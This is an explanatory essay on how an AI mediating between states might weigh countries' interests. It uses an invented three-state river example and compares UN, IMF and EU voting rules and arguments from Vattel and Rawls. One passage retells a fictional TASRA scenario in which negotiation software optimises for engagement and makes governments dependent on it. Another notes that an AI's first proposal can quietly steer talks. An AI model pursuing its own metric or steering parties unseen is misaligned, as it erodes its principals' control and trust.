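# Aggregating national interests when an AI mediates between states

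## What does an AI mediator between states have to weigh?

Aggregating national interests means combining several countries' gains and losses into one judgement about which settlement between them is better. Anyone who proposes or decides the terms of a treaty on water, trade or a border has to make this judgement, with or without numbers, because terms that suit one country usually involve some loss for another. Diplomats, judges and international officials do this work today. Language models can now draft an agreement in minutes and compare many variants of it, so how an AI doing this work should weigh each country has become a practical question. It could count every state equally. It could count people, so that a country of 100 million weighs ten times as much as a country of 10 million. Or it could give most weight to the people whose lives the settlement would change most.

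A third party can mediate or adjudicate. A mediator helps the sides reach an agreement, which binds only those who accept it. An adjudicator, such as a court or an arbitrator, makes a decision that binds the sides even if they dislike it, though between states this is usually only because they consented to the procedure beforehand. There is no public record of an AI adjudicating between states, and little of AI mediating between them outside the laboratory, so much of what follows about mediators' daily practice comes from smaller disputes. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates who handle disputes at work, in families, between businesses and in small-claims courts. Their experience applies to states only by analogy, though on some points the analogy is close.

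Each side in a mediation compares any offer with its no-deal outcome, which might be the status quo, a lawsuit or a war. People misjudge this outcome. A divorce mediator, called Sophie in the interviews, said that clients sometimes overestimate how well they would do in another process. She said a mediator cannot tell them so, but an AI perhaps could, by giving them the odds.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it leaves at least one side better off and none worse off. Since a government has little reason to sign a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal, a mediator looks for deals that are Pareto improvements on no deal. Negotiators use the term "zone of possible agreement" for the range of deals that every side could accept. The zone usually contains many deals, some better for one side and some better for another, so besides finding them, someone has to choose which to propose.

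### A river and three plans

Suppose three states share a river. State A, upstream, has 100 million people, B has 40 million and C has 10 million. They have asked an AI to mediate, and it has found three workable plans. Under plan P, A builds a large dam and sells cheap electricity to cities in all three countries. Under plan Q, A leaves most of the water to B and C, which open their markets to A's manufacturers in return. Under plan R, A builds a smaller dam and releases water to suit the farming and fishing seasons downstream.

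The states and all the numbers are invented. Each figure under a state's name is the average gain per person compared with no deal, on a scale where one point is the same benefit in every country. The example assumes such a scale exists, though whether one can is a hard question.

| Plan | A (100 million people) | B (40 million) | C (10 million) | States that like it best | Population-weighted sum (millions of points) |
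| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 6 | 2 | 1 | A | 690 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 4 | B and C | 540 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 3 | none | 550 |

All nine averages are above zero, so if the parties are the three states, every plan is a Pareto improvement on no deal, and a government that cares about its national average could sign any of them. The Pareto test doesn't help choose among the three plans, because moving from P to Q or R hurts A, moving back hurts B and C, and switching between Q and R in either direction hurts at least one state.

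Under state equality, each state counts the same whatever its size. If each government votes for the plan with the highest average gain at home, B and C outvote A and Q wins. Q also wins a head-to-head vote against either rival, and it wins if the mediator adds up the three national averages, which gives Q 12 points, R 10 and P 9.

Population weighting, which counts each state in proportion to its population, gives a different result. Economists use the term welfare weight for the number that multiplies a party's gain before the gains are added. Here the welfare weights are the populations, so in millions of points, P scores 100 × 6 + 40 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 690, Q scores 540 and R scores 550. P wins by a wide margin, but 600 million of its 690 million points come from A, and it is the worst of the three plans for both B and C.

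Both calculations use national averages, and an average can hide a great deal. Most people in the three countries live far from the water and would notice the treaty mainly in their electricity bills or in the shops. Some farm its banks or fish in it. Say that 10 million people in A, 10 million in B and 5 million in C live off the river. Their average gains look like this:

| Plan | A (10 million river people) | B (10 million) | C (5 million) | Sum (millions of points) |
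| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 6 | -4 | -8 | -20 |
| Q | -5 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 6 | 130 |

If only these 25 million people count, R wins easily, and P, the winner by population, is worse than no treaty. The two tables are consistent. Plan P brings the average person in C 1 point because the 5 million people away from the river gain 10 points each, while the 5 million along it lose 8 each.

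Counting river people fully and everyone else at zero is a crude form of stake weighting, the rule that people count in proportion to how much a decision affects them. A mediator might well find this too harsh on the city-dwellers, who also have something at stake. Suppose instead that a river person counts as 1 and anyone else as *w*, between 0 and 1. Subtracting the river people's gains from the national totals leaves 710 million points for everyone else under P, 490 million under Q and 420 million under R. In millions of points, P then scores -20 + 710*w* and R scores 130 + 420*w*. They are equal when *w* is 150/290, or about 0.52. R wins below that value, P wins above it, and Q never comes first. So in this example the mediator can choose without an exact theory of stakes, as long as it can judge whether a person in the city should count for more or less than roughly half as much as a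 person on the river. That is a moral judgment, which data on the river can't settle.

The choice of unit also changes which plans count as harmless. If the river people and the rest of each country are treated as separate groups, making six in total, P and Q are no longer Pareto improvements on no deal, because P hurts the river people of B and C and Q hurts those of A. Only R qualifies, and only narrowly, because the people of C who live away from the river gain nothing from it.

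A supporter of plan P can fairly reply that in both B and C the winners under P gain more in total than the losers lose (in C, 50 million points against 40 million), so those governments could tax the cities, compensate the river people and leave everybody better off. But the treaty by itself doesn't make them do it, and a mediator that scores P as if the compensation were certain is making a prediction about the domestic politics of two countries.

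### Why a mediator without power still has to choose

A mediator can't impose P, Q or R on anyone, so this may seem to be a problem only for adjudicators. Many human mediators would refuse even to recommend one of the three. Sophie told the interviewers that pushing a couple towards an agreement "is overstepping", and a colleague, Omar, said that deciding is not the mediator's job. An AI could follow the same rule and only summarise, translate and ask questions.

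That reduces the weighing but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the same mediators describe cases in which they stepped in. Stephen recalled a divorce in which the husband wanted to leave the wife on the street, and said he pressed the husband until the couple reached terms that Stephen thought fair. He had no authority over either spouse, but he judged how much the wife's interests should count and acted on that judgment. Business and small-claims mediators go further and often make recommendations.

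A suggestion can also influence the talks even when everyone is free to ignore it. Another interviewee, Lina, described a case in which an AI proposed a settlement figure. The figure became an anchor against which the parties measured every later offer, and the talks stalled. This is a single anecdote, but the river example shows why designers should worry about anchoring. A, B and C would each do better under any of the plans than under none, so whichever plan the AI writes up first has a good chance of becoming the one they negotiate over. If the AI presents P first because its training taught it to add up gains across people, it has applied population weighting to the dispute, possibly without anyone at the table having discussed it. If it proposes nothing, the states' bargaining strength will probably decide the outcome, which is also a form of weighting.

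### Positions and interests

The mediator first has to find out what each side wants, and what they say they want is a poor guide. Mediators teach this with a parable about two people who both demand the same orange. Asking why they want it reveals that one needs the pulp and the other the rind, so each can have all of what they need instead of half the orange. The demand for the orange is a position, and the need for the pulp or rind behind it is an interest. A state's demand for so many cubic metres of water a year is likewise a position, and the interest behind it may be irrigation in June, drinking water, or not looking weak before an election.

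Mediation between states has a second gap, because governments negotiate but the gains and losses fall on their people. Private mediators face a smaller version of this problem. Noah, a senior business mediator, described a lawyer who came to posture instead of settling and had to be kept in the background while Noah talked to the chief executive and the finance chief. Garcia Ayala and colleagues used such cases to imagine an AI assistant that would chart each side's demands on a screen and mark the zone of possible agreement. They then criticised the idea because the assistant can't tell a bluff from a need. It would plot the lawyer's extreme demand as a constraint as real as the company's own interests, and the zone would shrink. An AI mediator that relies on governments' opening positions would make the same mistake about whole countries. Noah could talk to the executives because they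 were there, but the fishers of C are absent from the talks, and only their government can sign.

A government can honestly report its country's interests and still leave out those of some of its people. C's government prefers Q to R because the national average is 4 points under Q and 3 under R. But C's river people do better under R, with 6 points against 4 under Q. Both facts concern the interests of C, and a mediator that hears only from the foreign ministry will learn only the first.

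The United Nations already has separate tools for the two kinds of evidence. UNRCCA, the UN centre for preventive diplomacy in Central Asia, describes a platform called Diplomatic Pulse that gathers official government statements. It also describes Remesh, where up to 1,000 people can join a live, anonymous, multilingual dialogue about local views. A mediator could compare the results from both. A thousand participants are very few for a basin with 25 million river people, and how the organisers choose them would matter a lot.

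Dialogue Action's *Peacebuilding & AI* (2025) gives reason for a more basic doubt about the tables. Drawing on round tables with mediators, officials and technology companies at the Alan Turing Institute in London and at Stanford University, it warns that parties to political and armed conflicts are rarely doing a simple cost-benefit analysis. Fear, grievance and what people are willing to die for keep them fighting even when outsiders can see a settlement that would benefit everyone. If that is right, a government may reject a plan that beats no deal on every measure in the tables, and a mediator that responds with better calculations will make no progress. The warning applies most to wars and probably less to fishing quotas or tariffs. Somebody still has to choose the weights when deciding what to offer once the parties are willing to talk. But the warning is a reason to treat the river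 example as an illustration of how the rules differ rather than a model of how peace is made.

### What AI does in diplomacy today

Mediators now use AI mostly for preparation and analysis, which is a long way from having it choose between P, Q and R. The UN's political affairs department (DPPA) set up an Innovation Cell in January 2020 to try out new technologies in conflict prevention and mediation. Its tools include the platforms for official statements and public dialogue. The UN has also trained political officers to build their own generative-AI agents for political analysis. Human mediators can learn more about a conflict from these systems, but they still decide what to propose.

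Professional mediators mostly want people to keep doing the job. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held a workshop with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. According to its 2026 report, *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, the participants felt most pressure from the number of actors in modern conflicts and from fragmented information, and worried most about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The researchers see uses for AI in translation, combining information, exploring scenarios and monitoring signed agreements. They want it to assist mediators, not replace their judgement, and would start narrowly, with a pilot tool for simulating scenarios and tests designed specifically for AI in mediation.

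But even a scenario simulator needs a way to report which scenarios went well. If it ranks them by total benefit, it will favour P on the river, and even a human mediator with full control of the process will be choosing from a list that is already weighted.

The UN's leadership largely agrees with the workshop. On 24 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that technology can support dialogue and mediation but cannot replace the human relationships and trust that peace depends on, as Arcia reported in *ONU expresa preocupación por efectos de IA en procesos de paz* (2026). In the same speech, which Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) covers at more length, Guterres said that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures. This matters for mediation because a small state might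 reasonably ask who built the mediator. The Council has only begun to consider such questions, and a new informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

Governments have moved faster where AI works for one side. Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund and serves as a special envoy of the Russian president, said at a conference in Russia in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing for negotiations. He described asking a model to write down ideas for what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then asking it how to make the agreement reflect the Russian position more and argue Russia's concerns better. The Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az reported his remarks under the headline *ИИ пишет мирный план по Украине* ("AI is writing a peace plan for Ukraine", 2026), but the words it quotes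 refer only to "some diplomatic" agreement. Dmitriev did not say which models were involved.

This is advocacy rather than mediation, and human advisers do it too. If A's delegation asked a capable model to make the river treaty reflect A's position more, the model would move the draft towards plan P, as it should for that client. B and C could ask for the opposite. All three drafts would be better argued, but nobody would have weighed one country's gain against another's. One-sided help may still make talks fairer if it reaches delegations with few staff. Cecilia Njenga, a director at the UN climate secretariat, made that case at a panel on climate negotiations, and the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) quotes Njenga's hope that AI could "level the playing field". Such help would change how well each state argues, but it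 wouldn't settle how much each state should count.

An AI that assists the mediator can't take one client's side, and it is less obvious whom it should follow. Garcia Ayala and colleagues call this the prioritization challenge. The agent has to determine whose values take precedence among the lead mediator, a co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the talks and the client paying for them. They argue that any choice will put the agent at odds with at least one of these. Between states, the list might include a great power sponsoring the talks, a UN envoy, the delegations and the company that trained the model.

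*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, calls it multi/single delegation when several people or groups depend on a single AI system. In one of its invented stories, a company's software helps neighbouring governments negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to increase user engagement, which its makers take as a sign that it works well, and it gets very good at settling the short-term disputes that trouble the officials who use it. Meanwhile, the agreements between their governments grow so complex that no ministry can manage foreign affairs without the software. Trade declines, and wars slowly become more frequent. Nothing like this has happened, and the story is no evidence that it will. But the software does weight some interests over others, because it serves the negotiating staff, a group that appears in neither of the river tables.

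## How do the UN, the IMF and the EU weigh their members?

Governments settled versions of the river problem long before AI, because every international organisation that votes has to decide how much each member's vote counts. In the United Nations General Assembly, each state has one vote. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, members with bigger economies have more votes. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws, a law usually needs support from enough states, and those states must represent enough of the EU's population.

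These rules are only indirect evidence about what a mediator should do. A voting weight applies to a yes or a no, while a welfare weight multiplies the size of a gain or loss, so a state's vote against a treaty counts the same whether the treaty would ruin it or only inconvenience it slightly. States also negotiated these rules when some had far more to offer than others. The rules show what governments have been willing to accept, which matters to any mediator that wants states to sign an agreement, but even eighty years of acceptance doesn't show that a rule is fair.

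### One vote each at the UN, and five vetoes

Article 2(1) of the UN Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". Article 18 accordingly gives each of the 193 members one vote in the General Assembly. Ordinary resolutions need a simple majority of the members present and voting. "Important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, the admission of new members and the budget, need two-thirds.

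India has about 150,000 times as many inhabitants as Tuvalu, but each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. If every member votes, a two-thirds majority is 129 states. By the UN's 2025 population estimates, the 129 least populous members have about 720 million people between them, just under 9 percent of the world's population. The 97 least populous, enough for a simple majority, have about 280 million, roughly as many as Indonesia alone. The 65 least populous have less than 1 percent of the world's people and could block a two-thirds majority. India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil have just over half of the world's people and seven votes.

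These coalitions show that a large majority in the Assembly is a poor guide to how many people live in the countries behind it. They are unlikely to form in practice, because small states such as Luxembourg and Eritrea have little in common besides their size and don't vote as a bloc.

Large states can tolerate having the same vote as small ones in the UN General Assembly partly because the Assembly can mostly only recommend, with the budget as the main exception. This usually makes it closer to a mediator than to an adjudicator. The Security Council has more power because all members agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions, and the Charter does not treat states equally in the Council.

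The UN Security Council has 15 members, ten of them elected for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote and requires nine votes for a decision. On non-procedural matters, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members", who are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any of the five can therefore veto a resolution by voting against it, though in practice an abstention doesn't count as a veto. The five have about a quarter of the world's people, most of them in China. France, with 0.8 percent of the world's population, has the same veto as China, with 17 percent. India has more people than either but no veto. The five were the main victors of the Second World War, and the smaller founding states accepted the veto because they expected a UN without the great powers to be worse.

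Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, a state outside the Security Council may join a discussion that specially affects its interests, but without a vote. Article 27 requires a Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council considers how to settle it peacefully, though members have mostly ignored this duty for decades. So on paper, a state with a high stake in a dispute gets a hearing but no vote, which is nearly the reverse of stake weighting. The drafters were following the old rule that nobody should be a judge in their own case. Anyone who wants a mediator to favour the most affected states needs some reply to that rule, because those states also have the strongest reason to press their own side.

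Governments have changed the size of the Security Council only once, with an amendment that took effect in 1965 and added four elected seats. They have been negotiating further reform in the General Assembly since 2009. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats for themselves and two for Africa. The African Union wants its two permanent seats to come with a veto for as long as the veto exists. A group that includes Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent members and would add only elected seats. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, world leaders promised to enlarge the Council and put Africa's claim first, but as of late 2026 the Council still has five permanent members and ten elected ones. An amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members.

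### Averaging the measures, or requiring all of them

Some reformers have worked on the General Assembly instead. Joseph Schwartzberg, a geographer at the University of Minnesota, proposed in 2004 that each state's voting weight should be the average of three percentages:

weight = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the state's share of the population of all UN members, C is its share of the contributions to the UN budget, and M is its share of the membership, currently 1/193, or about 0.52 percent, for every state. India now has about 17.9 percent of the population and pays about 1.1 percent of the budget, so its weight would be (17.9 + 1.1 + 0.5) / 3, or 6.5 percent. Tuvalu's weight would be 0.17 percent, nearly all of it from M. That is a third of its current weight in the General Assembly, but well over a thousand times its share of the population.

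With the data of the time, the United States had the largest weight at 9.1 percent, followed by China with 7.7, Japan with 7.3 and India with 6.0. On today's populations and budget assessments, China would lead with about 12.6 percent and Japan would fall to about 3, with no renegotiation needed. Schwartzberg would count only money that a state had actually paid, so a United States that paid nothing in some year would drop from about 8.9 percent to 1.6.

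Averaging different measures sets an exchange rate between them. In Schwartzberg's formula, having one percent of the world's population adds as much to a state's weight as paying one percent of the UN's regular budget, so about 82 million people currently count as much as about 35 million dollars a year. Schwartzberg could not derive this rate from a more basic principle, and gave each of the three measures a weight of one third. That's a reasonable convention, but a populous poor country could fairly ask for a different one.

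Richard Hudson, an American journalist and peace campaigner, proposed a "Binding Triad" that needs no exchange rate between states, population and budget contributions because it doesn't average them. A resolution of the General Assembly would become binding if it won three majorities in the same vote. In the best-known version, the states in favour would have to make up two-thirds of those voting, contain two-thirds of the population and pay two-thirds of the budget.

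No single state could block a resolution under this scheme, but small groups easily could. India and China together have about 35 percent of the world's people, enough to defeat the population test. The United States and China pay about 42 percent of the budget, enough to defeat the money test. The 65 least populous states could defeat the test of numbers. Unlike in Schwartzberg's scheme, a state or coalition can't make up for weakness on one measure with strength on another. The 129 least populous members, who can pass anything in today's Assembly, would have less than a third of the votes under Schwartzberg's average and could be outvoted on every question. Under Hudson's triad they couldn't pass a resolution alone, but they could block any resolution they all opposed.

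Neither plan has come close to adoption. Both would need the consent of the five states with a veto, and Hudson's would also let the Assembly, where those states have no veto, make binding decisions.

### The IMF's formula

The IMF assigns each member a quota rather than weighing members equally or by population. According to the preamble to the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (IMF, 2026), a member's quota determines how much it must pay in and, together with some basic votes, how many votes it has. The quota also guides how much the member can borrow and fixes its share when the Fund creates new reserves.

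The Fund's members agreed on the present formula in 2008. It calculates a quota share for each country as

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

where each of the four variables is the country's share of the world total. GDP is an average over three years. It blends GDP at market exchange rates, which gets 60 percent, with GDP at purchasing power parity, which gets 40 percent and allows for the fact that a haircut or a bus ride costs less in India than in Switzerland. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to the rest of the world and its receipts from it, averaged over five years. Variability measures how much its receipts and net capital flows swing around their trend. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets.

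The exponent, 0.95, slightly reduces the differences between countries. If one country's blended share is 1,000 times another's, raising both to the power 0.95 reduces the ratio to about 708. The Fund then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

Variability and openness come closer to stake weighting than anything else in these rules. A country whose export earnings fluctuate, or that trades a lot for its size, is more exposed to the crises the Fund exists to deal with, so it has more at stake in the Fund's decisions. But the formula measures exposure in money, so a billion-dollar swing counts the same in a rich country as in a poor one, where it might determine whether people can eat.

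The IMF's quota formula doesn't include population directly, but population has some effect through GDP, since of two countries with the same average income, the more populous one has the bigger economy. GDP makes up half the formula, and that half in effect counts people in proportion to their incomes. An AI that compared settlements by adding up gains in dollars could easily end up doing something similar.

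An IMF member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights, the Fund's unit of account, in its quota. Each member also gets the same number of basic votes. These made up more than a tenth of all votes in the 1940s and had shrunk to about 2 percent before a reform fixed their share at 5.502 percent. Split among 191 members, that is about 1,450 votes each. Tuvalu has only about 25 more from its quota, so almost all its voting power comes from the votes that every member receives equally.

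The table gives shares in percent. Its figures for Schwartzberg's formula assume that every state pays its UN contributions in full.

| Member | World population | Votes in the General Assembly | Votes under Schwartzberg's formula | Votes in the IMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4.2 | 0.52 | 8.9 | 16.5 |
| China | 17.2 | 0.52 | 12.6 | 6.1 |
| India | 17.8 | 0.52 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
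| Tuvalu | 0.0001 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The United States has about 26 times as many IMF votes per inhabitant as India, and Tuvalu has well over a thousand times as many as India.

Most IMF decisions need only a simple majority, and the Executive Board usually seeks consensus before voting. The biggest decisions, such as changing quotas, need 85 percent of the total voting power. The United States has 16.5 percent, so it can block them alone. No other member can, though Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Italy could do it together. Amending the Fund's founding treaty requires both 85 percent of the voting power and the approval of three-fifths of the members, with each member counted equally.

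### Why the IMF's shares barely move

China's economy tripled between 2010 and 2023, but its share of IMF quotas did not change. In October 2023, the US Treasury proposed that members pay in new money in proportion to their existing shares, according to AGBI, a Gulf business news site. The other G7 countries backed the plan, and so did India, although it would gain the most if shares were based on population. China also wanted more money for the Fund, but with a realignment of shares. To make the American plan easier to accept, members agreed to add a third African seat to the Executive Board.

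IMF members adopted the American plan that December. The decision completed the 16th general review of quotas, raising every member's quota by 50 percent and leaving voting shares unchanged, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. The larger quotas give the Fund more to lend.

IMF members postponed the argument about their shares. The Executive Board's proposal called for possible approaches to a realignment, including a new formula, by June 2025 (IMF, 2023). The deadline was later moved to spring 2026 and the task reduced to a "set of principles to guide future discussions", changes that the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group, criticised in *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025).

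Under the resulting Diriyah principles of April 2026, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, the poorest members should keep theirs, and reviews should avoid "excessive change" in any one member's share, up or down. Reforms should also be gradual and "widely acceptable". The IMF document records that members disagree on whether the 2008 formula still meets its own criteria, and a government on either side of the dispute could accept all of these principles.

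Applying the current formula to all quotas at once would change members' voting shares a great deal. Boston University's *A Challenging Imperative*, which summarises a report by Maia Colodenco, Florencia Asef Horno and Marina Zucker-Marques, puts the American vote at 13.99 percent in that case, below the 15 percent needed for a veto, and China's at 13.84 percent. Countries at the lower end of the income distribution would also lose shares, so the formula would not remedy their weak position. Increasing the basic votes instead would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. Emerging economies therefore don't all gain from the same reform, although they want a bigger voice as a group.

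The report objects that the formula's openness measure counts cross-border flows twice, which favours advanced economies. It also objects that the formula relies on market exchange rates, which is a fair complaint but applies to only 60 percent of the GDP term.

The United States also wants a new formula, presumably for different reasons. In April 2026 the U.S. Treasury said that any future quota realignment must be based on one. Since changing quotas takes 85 percent of the votes, no formula that ends the American veto can pass without American agreement. The Fund can't cut an unwilling member's quota either, and under the IMF resolution on the 16th review, a member must consent in writing even to an increase.

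Even the increase that leaves shares unchanged has stalled. It takes effect only when members with 85 percent of the quotas have consented, so it needs the consent of the United States, which holds about 17 percent. The United States had still not ratified the review by the April meetings, according to Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). Lawder reported for Reuters that a spending bill Congress passed in March had left the increase out. The Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was still optimistic that it would be approved within the year, according to Reuters' *IMF’s Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure ‘scary’ lending firepower* (2026). In May the Executive Board extended the consent deadline again, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026).

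The annual meetings in Bangkok in October did not change this. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 14 October that the administration was still working to secure approval from Congress. He also repeated the call for a new formula and cited the Diriyah principles as the basis for future reviews (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). A month earlier, finance chiefs of the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and China, had again asked for a stronger voice (Reuters, *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions*, 2026).

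In Bangkok the members also argued over what to call artificial intelligence in their joint text. The United States wanted "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026) reported that the final statement instead used "advanced intelligence technologies", and that all members had agreed on the language, according to the chair. When everyone has to agree, a member with 0.03 percent of the votes formally has the same power to object as one with 16.5 percent, though in practice the large member can usually hold out for longer.

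### The EU's double majority

Most EU laws need a "qualified majority" in the Council. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law, at least 55 percent of the member states (15 of 27) must vote for it, and those states must contain at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If the proposal comes from elsewhere, the required share of states rises to 72 percent (20 of 27). An abstention counts as a vote against.

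An EU law generally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and those in favour must have at least 65 percent of the EU's people. The 15 least populous members have only about 14 percent, so they can't pass a law on their own. The large members could easily block a law on population alone, so the treaties require a blocking minority to include at least four states. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 percent of the population. If only those three oppose a law, it passes, even though the 24 states in favour have only about 53 percent. If Malta, which has about 0.1 percent of the EU's people, also opposes it, the law fails.

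A double majority is attractive because its members don't have to agree on what they are counting. A Maltese minister can see the Council as a meeting of equal states that also checks the population figures, while a German minister can see it as a vote of 450 million people with some protection for small countries. Neither has to say how many citizens one state is worth, as they would under Schwartzberg's formula. The Council also revises the population figures every year, so when Spain's population grows, its weight grows too, without any parliament having to ratify the change.

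Members still had to bargain over the thresholds, because a higher population threshold would help large states block decisions, while a higher threshold for the number of states would help small ones. In the 2007 negotiations, Poland argued unsuccessfully for votes in proportion to the square root of population, an idea with some mathematical support. The governments kept unanimity for foreign policy, tax and the admission of new members, which are among the subjects they guard most closely, so each state has a veto there whatever its population.

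The same method works with money instead of people. The council of the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries, decides by consensus where it can. If it has to vote, a decision needs support from 60 percent of the participating countries and from countries that gave 60 percent of the contributions. The council therefore can't spend the fund's money over the objections of most recipients or of the main donors.

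An AI mediator could borrow the idea and propose only settlements that would pass on both counts, but in the river example this wouldn't determine which plan to choose. All three states gain from each of plans P, Q and R, so every state, and with it the whole population, would back any of the plans over no deal. Under the EU's two percentages, however, no plan could then replace another. B and C prefer Q to P, but they couldn't replace P because they have only a third of the people. If Q were in place, A would want to return to P but couldn't, because it is only one state of three. Votes to move to or from R would fail in the same way, so the states would keep whichever plan was proposed first.

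The deadlock would break if the rule required at least two states to block a plan, much as the EU requires at least four. B and C could then replace either P or R with Q, and A couldn't undo it. Without such a clause, the double majority rules out none of the three plans and leaves the choice to whoever makes the proposal, which is usually the Commission in the EU and would be the AI on the river.

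## Should states, people or those most affected count?

Governments accepted one vote per state in the General Assembly, but that doesn't make the rule fair. Lawyers and philosophers have argued separately for counting states equally, for counting people equally and for giving most weight to those with most at stake. It helps to ask what each argument would entitle someone to, because a right to refuse a deal is different from a claim to an equal share of its benefits.

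### The dwarf and the giant

The classic argument for state equality comes from Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist and diplomat. In *The Law of Nations* (1758), he starts from the premise that people are naturally equal in their rights. Nations consist of people, and they live side by side as free people would if there were no government over them, so nations are equal too. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", Vattel wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom.

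For Vattel, the equality of nations consists of equal rights. Whatever is lawful for one nation is lawful for all, and each judges for itself what its duties to the others require. Vattel rejected an earlier philosopher's idea that all nations belong to one great republic with its own laws. He argued that nations have no common authority, and that they need one less than individuals do because they can meet most of their own needs.

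Vattel's argument gives each state a veto rather than an equal weight in a sum. In the river case, it would forbid A to impose plan P on C, and it would forbid B and C to impose plan Q on A by two votes to one, since two sovereigns have no more authority over a third than one has. The veto rules out none of the three plans, because each gives every state more than it would get without a deal.

The comparison is weak because the dwarf and the giant have one life each, while A contains ten times as many lives as C. When a mediator adds up national averages, a person in C counts ten times as much as a person in A, and in the General Assembly a Tuvaluan counts about 150,000 times as much as an Indian. That's a strange conclusion to draw from the natural equality of human beings. Vattel could answer that a nation is a "moral person" with an understanding and a will of its own, but that wouldn't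 explain why a small nation's good should weigh as much as that of a nation ten times its size.

In *A Political Theory of State Equality*, Green (2023), a legal scholar at York, argues that states are equal because they are all political communities, in which people can argue about how to live together and act on the answer. A state can be unjust and undemocratic and still be a political community, because much valuable politics is a response to injustice. Equality can't be based on power, which varies between states, or on democracy, since many states aren't democracies. Human-rights records differ too. Germany and Turkey had about the same population in 2019, but the European Court of Human Rights had 182 pending cases against Germany and 9,236 against Turkey. Equality between states may also help keep the peace, but Green thinks it would have a basis even if it didn't.

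A partial reply to the objection that governments often don't speak for their people is that an outside power that overrides a dictator also overrides the opposition, which might have changed the country from within. But respecting a country as a place where politics happens doesn't require treating the dictator's demands as the population's interests. Green treats small states' votes in the UN as a consequence of legal equality, not its foundation, and doesn't claim that equality settles how states should behave.

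The idea that a state has one will is also problematic. Brown (2025), in *Legitimacy, Political Obligation, and Rule of Law beyond the Unitary State*, argues that much political philosophy tacitly assumes a unitary sovereign state, which is neither an accurate nor a realistic picture of governing institutions. In the river case, plan P hurts C's fishers and helps their compatriots, so it is hard to say what the single will of C would be.

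### Behind the veil of ignorance

The American philosopher John Rawls gave a different argument for the equality of peoples. In his theory of justice within one society, people choose its basic principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be. Rawls (1993), in *The Law of Peoples*, repeats the thought experiment with representatives of peoples, who don't know the size of their people's territory or population, its strength or its natural resources. Rawls expects them to choose familiar rules: peoples are free, independent and equal, they keep their treaties and honour human rights, and they don't intervene in one another's affairs or fight except in self-defence. A representative whose people might be tiny has good reason to refuse a rule that favours the large.

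The result protects small peoples from domination, not only from harm. If C's treatment depends on somebody adding up the total good of the basin, C is safe only while the total favours it. A right to refuse doesn't depend on that total, and it also lets C's people govern themselves, even in ways that outsiders think mistaken.

But the outcome depends on who stands behind the veil. Rawls's representatives choose general principles, not treaties, and Rawls didn't want them to gamble on averages, so the river example can only illustrate the point. Someone with an equal chance of representing A, B or C would expect 3 points from plan P, 4 from Q and about 3.3 from R. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the basin's 150 million people would expect 4.6 from P, 3.6 from Q and 3.7 from R. Q comes out ahead of P only because each people has one representative, whatever its size, and hiding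 a country's size wouldn't by itself produce that result.

Rawls made that choice because peoples organised by governments exist all over the world, and any principles for them have to be acceptable to their public opinion. He also compares territory to property, which tends to deteriorate unless a definite owner looks after it and bears the loss. This is a sensible reason for making C responsible for its own riverbank. It works less well for A's dam, because much of the loss falls on people downstream whom A's government doesn't answer to.

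Rawls doesn't treat all states as equals either. *The Incoherence between Rawls’s Theories of Justice* notes that he grants representation only to "well-ordered" peoples, which are liberal or at least decent, and leaves out outlaw states, benevolent absolutisms and societies burdened by bad conditions. A mediator can't be so selective, because disputes often involve such governments. Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, objects that Rawls wrote rules for "a vanished Westphalian world" of largely self-contained states. Buchanan finds the method plausible but thinks the representatives would choose quite different principles if they remembered that global institutions also shape people's lives.

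### More states, more votes

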